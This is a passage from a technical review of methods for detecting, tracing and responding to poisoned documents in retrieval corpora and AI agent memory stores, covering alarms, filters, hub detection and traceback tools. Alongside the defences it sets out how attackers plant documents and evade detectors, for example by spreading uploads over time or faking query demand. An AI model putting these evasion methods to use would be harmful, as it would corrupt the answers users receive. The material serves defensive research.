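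This was one of the better outcomes. Poisoning three of the five copies produced a wrong final answer 60% of the time on factual questions that the group answered correctly without an attack, about three quarters of the rate for a single agent. The clean copies supplied contrary evidence, but the orchestrator often gave it too little weight. Newer models may do better. In a related attack, Liu and colleagues had three agents argue for the same false answer, and the attack's success rate fell from 28% with GPT-4o to 3% with GPT-6 Astra.

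### What to do after an alarm

An operator can rule out the innocent explanations first, since they take the least work to check:

1. Run a fresh batch of questions, in case the alarm was a matter of chance.
2. Run the current model, retriever and judge on the frozen snapshot. If the disagreement rate has risen there too, one of these components has changed.
3. Recalculate the reference rate for the current mix of questions.
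4. If the rise remains, list the questions on which the live corpus contradicts the model and the snapshot does not.
5. Check a random sample from this list against an independent source, and record whether the corpus, the model, both or neither is right.
6. If the corpus is often wrong, trace the documents behind those answers.

Step 4 makes checking much more efficient. In the earlier paired example with 500 questions, the live corpus contradicted the model on 165, and about 23 of those retrieved answers were planted. Checking five of the 165 at random would find a planted answer 53% of the time. The snapshot agreed with the model on 22 of the 165, and the live corpus returned a planted answer for 16 of those 22. Checking five of the 22 would almost certainly find one.

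If true news caused the rise instead, those 16 retrieved answers would be correct, and the operator could accept the reviewed documents into the next reference snapshot. A single false answer is weak evidence of poisoning, because ordinary corpora contain mistakes. The evidence would be much stronger if most of the sampled answers were false and their documents had arrived at about the same time.

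The operator can also ask the model again without retrieval, this time with today's date in the prompt. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied cases where models gave an outdated answer even though other prompts showed that they had learned the newer one. Adding the date produced the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases. If the model switches to the answer in the corpus, that is evidence for the corpus, because poison added after training can't have affected what the model learned. If it doesn't switch, the operator learns little, since the newer answer may not have been in the training data.

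Whoever checks the sample should read the source in full. In the PayPal case, Luna ran one web search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed that Chriss was still chief executive, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Across the models that Walters and colleagues tested on a fixed set of search results, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model opened no page, and 1.3% were when it opened a page and cited it. An automated checker should therefore receive the whole page and its date. A person still needs to confirm that the page doesn't draw on the suspect documents.

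### Choosing a response

An operator may have to act before these checks are complete. The main options are to restore the snapshot, quarantine recent documents, answer from memory or abstain. The worked example below compares most of them on 1,000 questions about the familiar subject. It assumes that the live corpus is correct except where it has been poisoned, that the system gives whatever answer it retrieves, and that the model can answer 700 of the questions correctly from memory. The snapshot is clean, but 50 answers have changed since it was taken.

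| Response | Poison has hit 10% of answers | Poison has hit 50% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using the live corpus | 900 right, 100 wrong | 500 right, 500 wrong |
| Restore the snapshot | 950 right, 50 wrong | 950 right, 50 wrong |
| Answer everything from memory | 700 right, 300 wrong | 700 right, 300 wrong |
| Abstain where the two answers disagree | 630 right, 10 wrong, 360 unanswered | 350 right, 50 wrong, 600 unanswered |

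Restoring a clean snapshot works best here because little has changed since it was made. If true news caused the alarm, restoring the snapshot makes 50 correct answers wrong for no benefit. Suppose there was either no attack or one that hit 10% of answers. Restoring the snapshot then reduces the expected number of wrong answers if the probability of an attack is above 50%. If a planted answer does ten times as much harm as an outdated one, the threshold falls to 5%.

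*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated evidence, including medical advice that had since been reversed, could overturn answers that models got right without retrieval. A snapshot should also replace the live corpus instead of being added to it. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI agents' memory, found that an obsolete fact can override its correction when the model retrieves both. The obsolete facts in that benchmark were often true and the corrections invented, which may have made the old versions more persuasive.

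Quarantine removes suspect documents from the index and keeps them for review. The operator can quarantine one source or one week of additions, which removes less genuine news than a full restoration. However, it will miss poison from other sources, and it will miss false edits to older documents if the system selects documents only by the date they were first added. The operator also needs some knowledge of where the poison came from, which the disagreement rate does not provide.

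In this example, abstaining on every disagreement at a hit share of 10% prevents 90 wrong answers but also withholds 270 right ones. The retrieved answer is therefore right in 75% of disagreements, and it is right in fewer than half only when poison has changed more than a quarter of all answers. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

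Answering every question from memory is better than using the live corpus only if the hit share is above the model's own error rate of 30%. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that falling back on memory for selected questions can work much better. Its system splits the retrieved passages into individual claims, uses an entailment model to find which claims from different passages support or contradict each other, and searches for evidence against the most important claims.

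MIRAGE then removes claims until the rest are reasonably consistent. If few contradictions remain and the surviving claims come from enough different websites, the language model answers from those claims. Otherwise, it answers from memory.

Eletter and colleagues tested this on questions that need long answers, using GPT-4o-mini to insert errors into half or all of the retrieved passages. The table shows average factuality scores with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, and the share of questions across the four datasets for which MIRAGE accepted the retrieved evidence. The score is higher for answers that contain many supported factual claims.

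| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE | Retrieval accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 85.3 | 87.6 | 87.2% |
| Half polluted | 53.9 | 83.4 | 48.6% |
| All polluted | 39.9 | 78.0 | 0% |

Without any retrieval, the model scored 75.9. Memory was therefore 36 points better than fully polluted retrieval and only 9 points worse than clean retrieval. (MIRAGE's 78.0 on polluted passages also came from memory, since it rejected all the evidence. The small difference from 75.9 presumably reflects a different prompt.)

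These results depend on the false passages contradicting each other, which they often did because GPT-4o-mini altered each one separately. An attacker could avoid this by repeating one false claim in every passage, and Eletter and colleagues warn that their system may rate coordinated misinformation as trustworthy. In that situation, an operator could use the batch alarm and the checks above to decide when to switch to the model's memory, perhaps only for the affected topic. But memory is a poor substitute on questions about recent changes, where Luna got only 23% right.

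## Other statistics over many questions, and tracing the documents

Some attacks barely change the disagreement rate because they affect few questions, or questions that the model can't answer. They can still leave traces in the retrieval log, the record of which documents the retriever returned for each question. Statistics on that log don't use the model's own answers, so they work as well for questions about a company's private procedures, which the model can't answer by itself, as for questions about world capitals.

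### New documents that only one question retrieves

Ideally, a filter would catch poison before it entered the corpus. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, proposed one that uses a fixed set of M sample questions, called sentinels. It gives each new document d the score

h(d) = (number of sentinels for which d would be in the top k results) / M

and sets the document aside if the score is too high. Most documents suit very few questions, so the limit in their test was only about four of 5,571 sentinels. The filter caught every effective attack in the main test, where each planted document aimed to reach many questions, and flagged about 1% of ordinary documents.

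Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, then defeated their own filter by writing ten documents that closely matched a single target question. Each document reached too few sentinels to exceed the limit, but together they filled all ten places in the retrieved set, in a corpus of 100,000 documents. The documents were ordinary text that combined the question's wording with a made-up code as the answer. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, repeated the code for 88% of targets and never did so without the attack.

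Checking new documents in batches helped only partly. A test for groups of very similar documents caught the original attack, but the attacker could make the documents less alike. The altered documents then took an average of 4.5 of the ten places despite all the filters, and 7.8 on a second corpus.

Pathak and Sharma argue that no filter can close this gap if it uses only the embedding vectors of the new documents and the sentinels. Ten genuine pages about an obscure product would also form a tight group in an area that few sentinels cover. If A is the distribution of attack batches and B the distribution of genuine ones, then for any such filter

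recall − false alarm rate ≤ TV(A, B),

where recall is the share of attacks that the filter flags. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to the same event. If it is zero, the filter must flag genuine uploads as often as attacks.

The inequality holds for any two distributions, so the argument depends on whether TV is close to zero. Pathak and Sharma tested this by training a classifier on thousands of batches, using every measurement available to such a filter. It separated attacks perfectly from batches of established content, but did no better than chance at separating them from genuine material in the same sparsely covered areas (AUROC 0.46). At a 1% false alarm rate on a realistic mixture of uploads, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the genuine uploads in those areas.

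However, those genuine uploads were partly artificial, because Pathak and Sharma moved the vectors of real document groups to the relevant areas. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often real uploads end up there. Their claim to have defeated every ingestion filter is also too broad, because the proof doesn't cover filters that read the text or check its author. A perplexity filter flagged none of the attack documents, but a check for the question's wording, like the one in TRIS, might have caught them until the attacker paraphrased the question.

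Their alternative is to wait until people ask questions and then combine two measurements:

- Recency is the share of a question's retrieved documents that entered the corpus within a recent period.
- Demand concentration is high when few distinct questions retrieve the same group of new documents.

The detector raises an alarm only when the documents retrieved for a question are recent and few other questions retrieve them. After a product launch, new pages may fill the retrieved set for a question about the price, but questions about the battery and the warranty will retrieve them too. Ten planted documents about one payment procedure will fill the retrieved set for a question about that procedure and appear for almost no others.

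Pathak and Sharma tested this on attacks against 300 target questions and on 300 genuine uploads about other topics. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector caught all 300 attacks, while the best ingestion filter caught 4.2%. The detector raised no alarms on the 714 benign questions that retrieved the genuine uploads.

With no false alarms in 714 questions, the true false-alarm rate for similar questions is probably below about 0.4%. But these uploads covered topics that several people were asking about. A genuine page that answers one employee's unusual question would produce the same pattern as an attack, so a company wiki could have many more false alarms.

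The attackers in this test also made no attempt to avoid the detector. Pathak and Sharma describe four ways they could:

- Target a popular question and accept fewer places in the retrieved set. Many differently worded questions would then retrieve the planted documents.
- Spread the attack over a few questions that people already ask often.
- Add the documents slowly. If the recent period is 30 days and the attacker adds one document every ten days, only about three of the ten will count as recent at any time.
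- Submit fake questions to make the planted documents appear to be in demand.

They also acknowledge that they tested a fixed corpus of English text and used a single vector per document for retrieval. Systems that combine vectors with keyword search might behave differently.

### Documents that turn up for unrelated questions

An attacker who wants to affect many questions with few documents needs each document to appear in many retrieved sets. Researchers call such a document a hub. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted hubs appear for 20% to 50% of questions or more, compared with 2% to 5% for normal documents.

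The range for normal documents can't be typical of a large corpus. If each question retrieves k of N documents, the average document appears in the results for k/N of questions, or 0.01% when k is 10 and N is 100,000. In a corpus of that size, even a document that appeared for 1% of unrelated questions would stand out.

Habler and colleagues run thousands of sample questions, count how often each document appears, and compare the count with the median. They also measure how widely its appearances are spread over n groups of similar questions. If a share pⱼ of the appearances comes from group j, then

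spread = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log n.

The score is 0 when all appearances come from one group and 1 when they are split evenly among all groups. Hubs designed to reach all kinds of questions scored 0.92, while those aimed at one topic scored 0.06.

In two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs and the top 20 included all ten. In a test on a million genuine web passages, 99.9% scored below about 5, while the hubs in the smaller collections scored 13 to 17. The gap is encouraging, but Habler and colleagues did not plant hubs among the million passages.

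The method can miss a hub that targets one topic. In one test, 15 harmless hubs that appeared for all kinds of questions took all the top places, ahead of ten planted hubs aimed at a single topic. Rerunning the scan with only that topic's questions found all ten. Detection also gets worse as planted documents shift the baseline. Averaged over five collections, AUROC fell from 1.00 when at most 2% of the documents were planted to 0.82 at 30%.

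Naturally popular documents are the main source of false alarms. The filter in *When Global Gating Is Enough* flagged 86% of the most frequently retrieved 1% of genuine documents on one corpus and 94% on another. Pathak and Sharma conclude that retrieval counts alone can't separate popular genuine documents from planted hubs, and suggest checking where the documents came from. An operator could also run the same questions on a trusted snapshot of the knowledge base and ignore documents that were already popular there.

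The sample questions also have to stay up to date. *Coverage Is Not Redundancy* (2026) explains that such a check works well on a stable mix of questions, because any document that many users retrieve also appears often in a representative sample. If users' interests change, an old sample can miss a new hub.

An attack can also create hubs by accident. *Semantic Chameleon* describes pairs of planted documents with harmful security advice, meant to be retrieved only for one target question. In a pilot of nine attacks on a Wikipedia corpus, benign questions retrieved planted documents 50% to 70% of the time. In a further 25 attacks, the average rates were between 92% and 100%. According to the paper, security terms are rare in an encyclopedia, so the planted documents matched any question with a vaguely related word.

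These rates come from very small samples. Each scenario had only five benign questions, and the 25 attacks used a sample of 2,000 articles, which left the planted documents with little competition. The method also deliberately made one document in each pair similar to benign questions, which probably raised the rates further. On a corpus of security discussions, where such terms are common, about half of 50 attacks (the paper gives both 48% and 62%) kept benign retrieval below 30%. An operator therefore can't rely on benign retrieval to reveal narrow attacks.

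### Disagreements that share a source or date

The operator can learn more from the individual disagreements than from their total. For each one, the operator can record which document supports the retrieved answer, who supplied it and when it arrived. Planted documents may then show up as an unusual cluster. This still requires a model that knows some of the answers, but it can reveal an attack too small to trigger the main alarm.

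Nobody appears to have measured how well this works, so here is an invented example. A batch of 500 questions produces 165 disagreements, below the alarm threshold of 175. Documents added this week supply 40 of the retrieved answers, and 25 of those answers are planted.

| Supporting document added | Questions | Disagreements | Expected at a rate of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this week | 460 | 138 | 138 |
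| This week | 40 | 27 | 12 |
| Total | 500 | 165 | 150 |

If new documents contradicted the model as often as old ones, the chance of 27 or more disagreements among 40 questions would be about one in a million. If the operator also checked 50 weeks and 200 sources, or 250 tests in total, the chance of such an extreme result in at least one of them would still be only about 0.03%.

However, new documents should contradict the model more often, because many of them report events that happened after its training. If the usual rate for week-old documents were 0.60, a clean week would produce at least 27 disagreements about 21% of the time. The operator therefore has to compare new documents with earlier batches that were equally new when they were checked.

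The best way to group the disagreements depends on the attack. In UniC-RAG, each planted text targeted 5 to 20 questions, so false answers could cluster on individual documents. PoisonedRAG used five separate texts for each question, so an operator would have to look for a shared source or date. An attacker could hide both by adding the texts from several accounts over a long period.

*Semantic Chameleon* tested a related detector that doesn't use disagreements but flags documents that repeatedly appear together in retrieved sets. It performed poorly, with a best F1 score (which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector) of 0.18 on Wikipedia and 0.003 on the security corpus.

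The table compares these signals with the disagreement rate.

| Signal | What it needs | Attacks it can detect | Common causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | Internal and retrieved answers, and a clean reference rate | Broad attacks on questions the model can answer | True news, a new mix of questions, or a change of model or judge |
| New documents that few questions retrieve | A retrieval log and the date each document arrived | Sudden attacks on questions that people rarely ask | Genuine uploads on obscure subjects |
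| Documents retrieved for unrelated questions | A broad, current sample of questions | A few documents that reach many questions | Naturally popular documents |
| Disagreements that share a source or date | Both answers, and the source and date of each supporting document | Attacks from one source or period, on questions the model can answer | Batches of true news, or a careless but honest source |

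### From an alarm to the documents

After an alarm flags suspicious questions, the operator still has to find the documents responsible. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, calls this traceback. Some methods identify whole documents, while others identify the exact words behind an answer.

TRACE, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, starts from one question and its retrieved set. It doesn't need to know which answer is wrong, but it does need the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output. These are available for open-weight models but not normally for commercial ones. With five retrieved passages, the method works as follows:

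1. In each passage, find the five words (strictly, tokens) that most affect the probability of the model writing "Yes, the answer is:". Ignore punctuation, very common words and words from the question.
2. Keep any word or phrase that makes this list in at least four passages.
3. For each one, find the words that most affect the probability of the model writing that phrase. Raise an alarm if the same influential words recur in at least three passages.

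TRACE uses the agreement between planted passages that causes outlier detectors to fail. Against PoisonedRAG, it detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean retrieved sets, averaged over three small models and three datasets. In 81% of attacks, the words it reported included part of the attacker's answer.

But genuine passages also agree about well-documented facts. On 17 clean retrieved sets chosen because at least three passages supported the right answer, the false alarm rate was 39%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE can't distinguish a true consensus from a false one and that attacks with a single planted document are outside its scope.

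TRACE is therefore more useful after an alarm than as a check on every question. If 10 of 1,000 questions were poisoned, it would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 130 others. In the earlier paired example, 16 of the 22 retrieved answers that newly contradicted the model were planted. If the same error rates applied, TRACE would flag about 14 of those 16 and about one of the other six.

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) starts from a suspicious answer and a log of the exact passages the model read. The method only requires rerunning the model, so it also works with commercial models. In the paper's example, a model says the capital of Australia is Sydney. One of the three passages it read names Canberra as the capital, another says Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and the third, which was planted, says Sydney is the capital.

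The method first hides the highest-ranked text that contains the suspicious answer and reruns the model. If the answer persists, the method hides passages one at a time to find the one with the most effect. It then repeats this with sentences and phrases, and halves the phrase with the most effect until only a short piece remains. When several pieces of text support the same false answer, it keeps the first one hidden and searches again, for up to three rounds by default.

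Cui and Liu tested this with five attacks and six models. Average F1 scores for finding the planted characters ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO, depending on the attack. Between 0% and 13% of the marked characters were wrongly marked on Natural Questions, and between 0% and 23% on MS-MARCO.

These scores cover only wrong answers that matched a planted claim, so they don't show how often the method would trace the model's own mistakes to a genuine passage. Cui and Liu caution that searching for the suspicious answer may favour attacks that state it openly. Some attacks also leave no false answer to trace because the model declines to answer, as GPT-5 mini did on 88% to 97% of the attacked questions.

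MemAudit, from Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combines evidence from several harmful events. It was built for AI agents that store records of past tasks, and it needs the whole store, a list of harmful events and a way to replay them. For each event, it deletes one retrieved record m at a time, runs retrieval and the agent again, and computes

influence(m) = h(original output) − h(output without m),

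where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. It adds up each record's influence over all the events. A second score measures how strongly the record contradicts similar records in the store. After rescaling both, MemAudit gives influence a weight of 0.6 and contradiction a weight of 0.4, then removes the records with the highest totals.

The table gives attack success with GPT-4o. The first task was answering multiple-choice questions. The second was shopping online, where the attack steered the agent towards a particular product.

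| Records removed | Questions, 20% of store poisoned | Shopping, 15% of store poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 83% |
| Most frequently retrieved | 67% | 69% |
| Highest influence | 32% | 48% |
| Highest contradiction | 46% | 47% |
| Highest combined score | 0% | 0% |

Removing the most frequently retrieved records barely helped, so retrieval frequency is a poor guide here to which records are responsible. The zeros in the last row are probably optimistic. They come from a weight of 0.6 on influence, which Tan and colleagues chose without reporting a separate test. Attack success on the questions was 34% with a weight of 0.4 and 29% with 0.8. For another model, DeepSeek, one of their tables reports 10% and another reports 0% for the same setting.

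MemAudit fails abruptly as the poisoned share of the store grows. With a quarter of the store poisoned, attack success on the questions was still 60% after the removal, and with half poisoned it was 90%. On the shopping task, it was 87% with 24% poisoned.

The influence score has the same weakness as ZKIP, the RAGuard step that removes one passage at a time. If five records support the same harmful output, deleting any one leaves four, and another planted record may take its place, so all five get an influence of 0. The contradiction score also weakens, because a planted record no longer looks unusual when the records around it agree with it.

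The same problem could arise in a document corpus even if a much smaller share of it is poisoned, because a few planted documents can fill a retrieved set. An operator could instead delete everything that one source added in a given week and rerun the affected questions, though nobody seems to have tested this. Tan and colleagues suggest returning a heavily poisoned store to an earlier version.
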